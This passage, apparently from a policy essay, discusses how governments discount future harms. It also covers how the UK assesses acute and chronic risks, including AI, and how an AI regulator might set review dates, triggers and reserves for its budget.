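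The growth argument is weaker for lives and rights, because being richer doesn't make death less bad. The Treasury's guidance has therefore used a lower rate of 1.5% for health. The argument is also weak for catastrophes that would leave people poorer. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent review for the Treasury, recommends 3% for most projects over the first 30 years but 1.5% for "social insurance", meaning projects that help most when society is doing badly. Its examples are pandemic preparedness and measures against the largest terrorist attacks. On its full schedule of rates, harm in 50 years would count about 52% as much as the same harm today for social insurance, compared with 25% for an ordinary project.

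They don't discuss AI, but preventing an AI-assisted biological attack seems to fit their definition, while auditing hiring tools probably doesn't. They also recommend showing undiscounted costs and benefits for projects that affect future generations, so that people can discuss fairness separately. This is sensible, because a minister who sees only the discounted total can't tell how much of the harm falls on people who aren't born yet.

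Equal regard also brings back the problem of very small probabilities, because it allows the longtermist calculation in which even a very small chance of protecting trillions of possible future people outweighs any present harm.

The discount rate can also change with the government. The White House's *Valuing the Future* (2024) explains that the Biden administration replaced earlier rates of 3% and 7% with 2%. In September 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency told staff to return to 3% and 7% in its tool for estimating the health benefits of cleaner air, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. A harm 50 years away counts for 0.37 of the same harm today at a 2% rate, but only 0.03 at 7%. A new administration can therefore reduce the weight given to that harm about elevenfold without any new evidence about it.

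Unlike discounting at a steady rate, present bias makes people change their minds as a date approaches. A minister might prefer preventing 100 units of harm this year to preventing 110 next year, but prefer preventing 110 units in eleven years to 100 in ten. When the tenth year arrives, the minister prefers to prevent the 100 units. A steady 3% rate never causes this reversal, because 110 units always count as much as about 107 units a year earlier. Present bias explains how a government can sincerely plan, every year, to start training inspectors next year. One remedy is to commit the money in advance, so that a later minister has to cancel the training publicly to avoid paying for it.

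### Britain's separate plans for sudden and slow risks

The UK government assesses sudden and slow risks in separate documents. Its National Risk Register covers acute risks, which are events that need an emergency response, such as floods and terrorist attacks. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026) counts 95 of them. Officials score each by impact and likelihood, looking two years ahead for malicious acts and five years ahead for other risks, because malicious threats can change much faster.

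The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, first published in July 2025, covers 26 problems, including AI, that gradually damage the economy, security or people's way of life. One chapter describes both biased decisions caused by flawed training data and the possible use of advanced AI to design biological weapons. The document uses scenarios and workshops instead of likelihood scores, which it describes as less effective for risks that are continuous and affect many systems at once.

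Assessing chronic risks separately makes sense for emergency planners, who need to know what to stockpile and whom to train. The Cabinet Office gave this as its reason for leaving chronic risks out of the 2023 Register. But the separate assessment took almost two years to appear. In the meantime, AI and climate change were no longer in the main public document, as Owen (2023) reported in *Climate change dropped from government risk register*.

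Some AI risks belong in both documents. In February 2026, a member of parliament asked whether the next Register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister replied that the government kept all risks under review and that the existing Register referred to AI as a chronic risk (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Loss of control could develop gradually, but it could also be an emergency lasting a few hours, for which emergency services would need a plan.

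The government does connect the two documents. Whenever it updates the Register, the officials responsible for each acute risk have to show how chronic risks could make it worse. For example, AI can automate cyberattacks and let less skilled people carry them out. This is a good way to keep chronic risks in emergency plans, but it doesn't help a minister divide a budget between chronic and acute risks, because the chronic risks have no scores to compare with the acute ones.

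### Review dates, triggers and reserves

Any division of a budget will become outdated, so it should come with a review date. The government now reassesses the Register's risks on a rolling basis, but it has promised a new analysis of chronic risks only before the end of this Parliament, which could be in 2029. That is slow for AI because, according to the 2025 analysis, the computing power used to train AI models doubles every three to four months. At that pace, it would grow more than 4,000-fold in four years. Even if the true pace is much slower, an assessment from 2025 will be a poor guide to the models of 2029.

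Freeman and Groom suggest that the Treasury review the discount rate every five years, or sooner if growth forecasts change substantially. An AI regulator could similarly review its budget every year, or sooner if a specified event occurs.

The regulator can use the break-even points in the example to decide when to reconsider its budget. It should do so if the chance of catastrophe approaches 4% or if trials suggest that the measure against it could remove 8% of the risk. It has to start recruiting specialists earlier, because that takes time. If the estimated chance is rising by one percentage point a year and recruitment takes two years, the regulator should start when the chance reaches 2%.

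If-then triggers like those that tighten controls on a model could also release money. For example, a sharp rise in upheld complaints about hiring tools could trigger funding for more audits. A single shocking incident is a worse trigger, since it may attract a lot of attention without changing the probability of harm much. Triggers should also cut a programme's funding if its measure turns out not to work.

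Moving money quickly is easier if some of it is unspent. The UK keeps national stockpiles and expert response teams that can help in many kinds of emergency. An AI regulator could hold a tenth of its budget in reserve, but in the example this would leave about 4 units of discrimination in place every year. The reserve would be worthwhile only if it prevented more harm than that on average. For instance, if there were a 10% chance each year of an emergency in which the money would prevent 60 units of harm, the reserve would prevent an average of 6 units a year.

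Staff can serve as a cheaper reserve because they don't have to sit idle. A statistician could audit hiring tools in most years and help analyse tests of a new model when they are urgent. The regulator would still need to keep a few specialists, such as virologists, whom the statistician couldn't replace.
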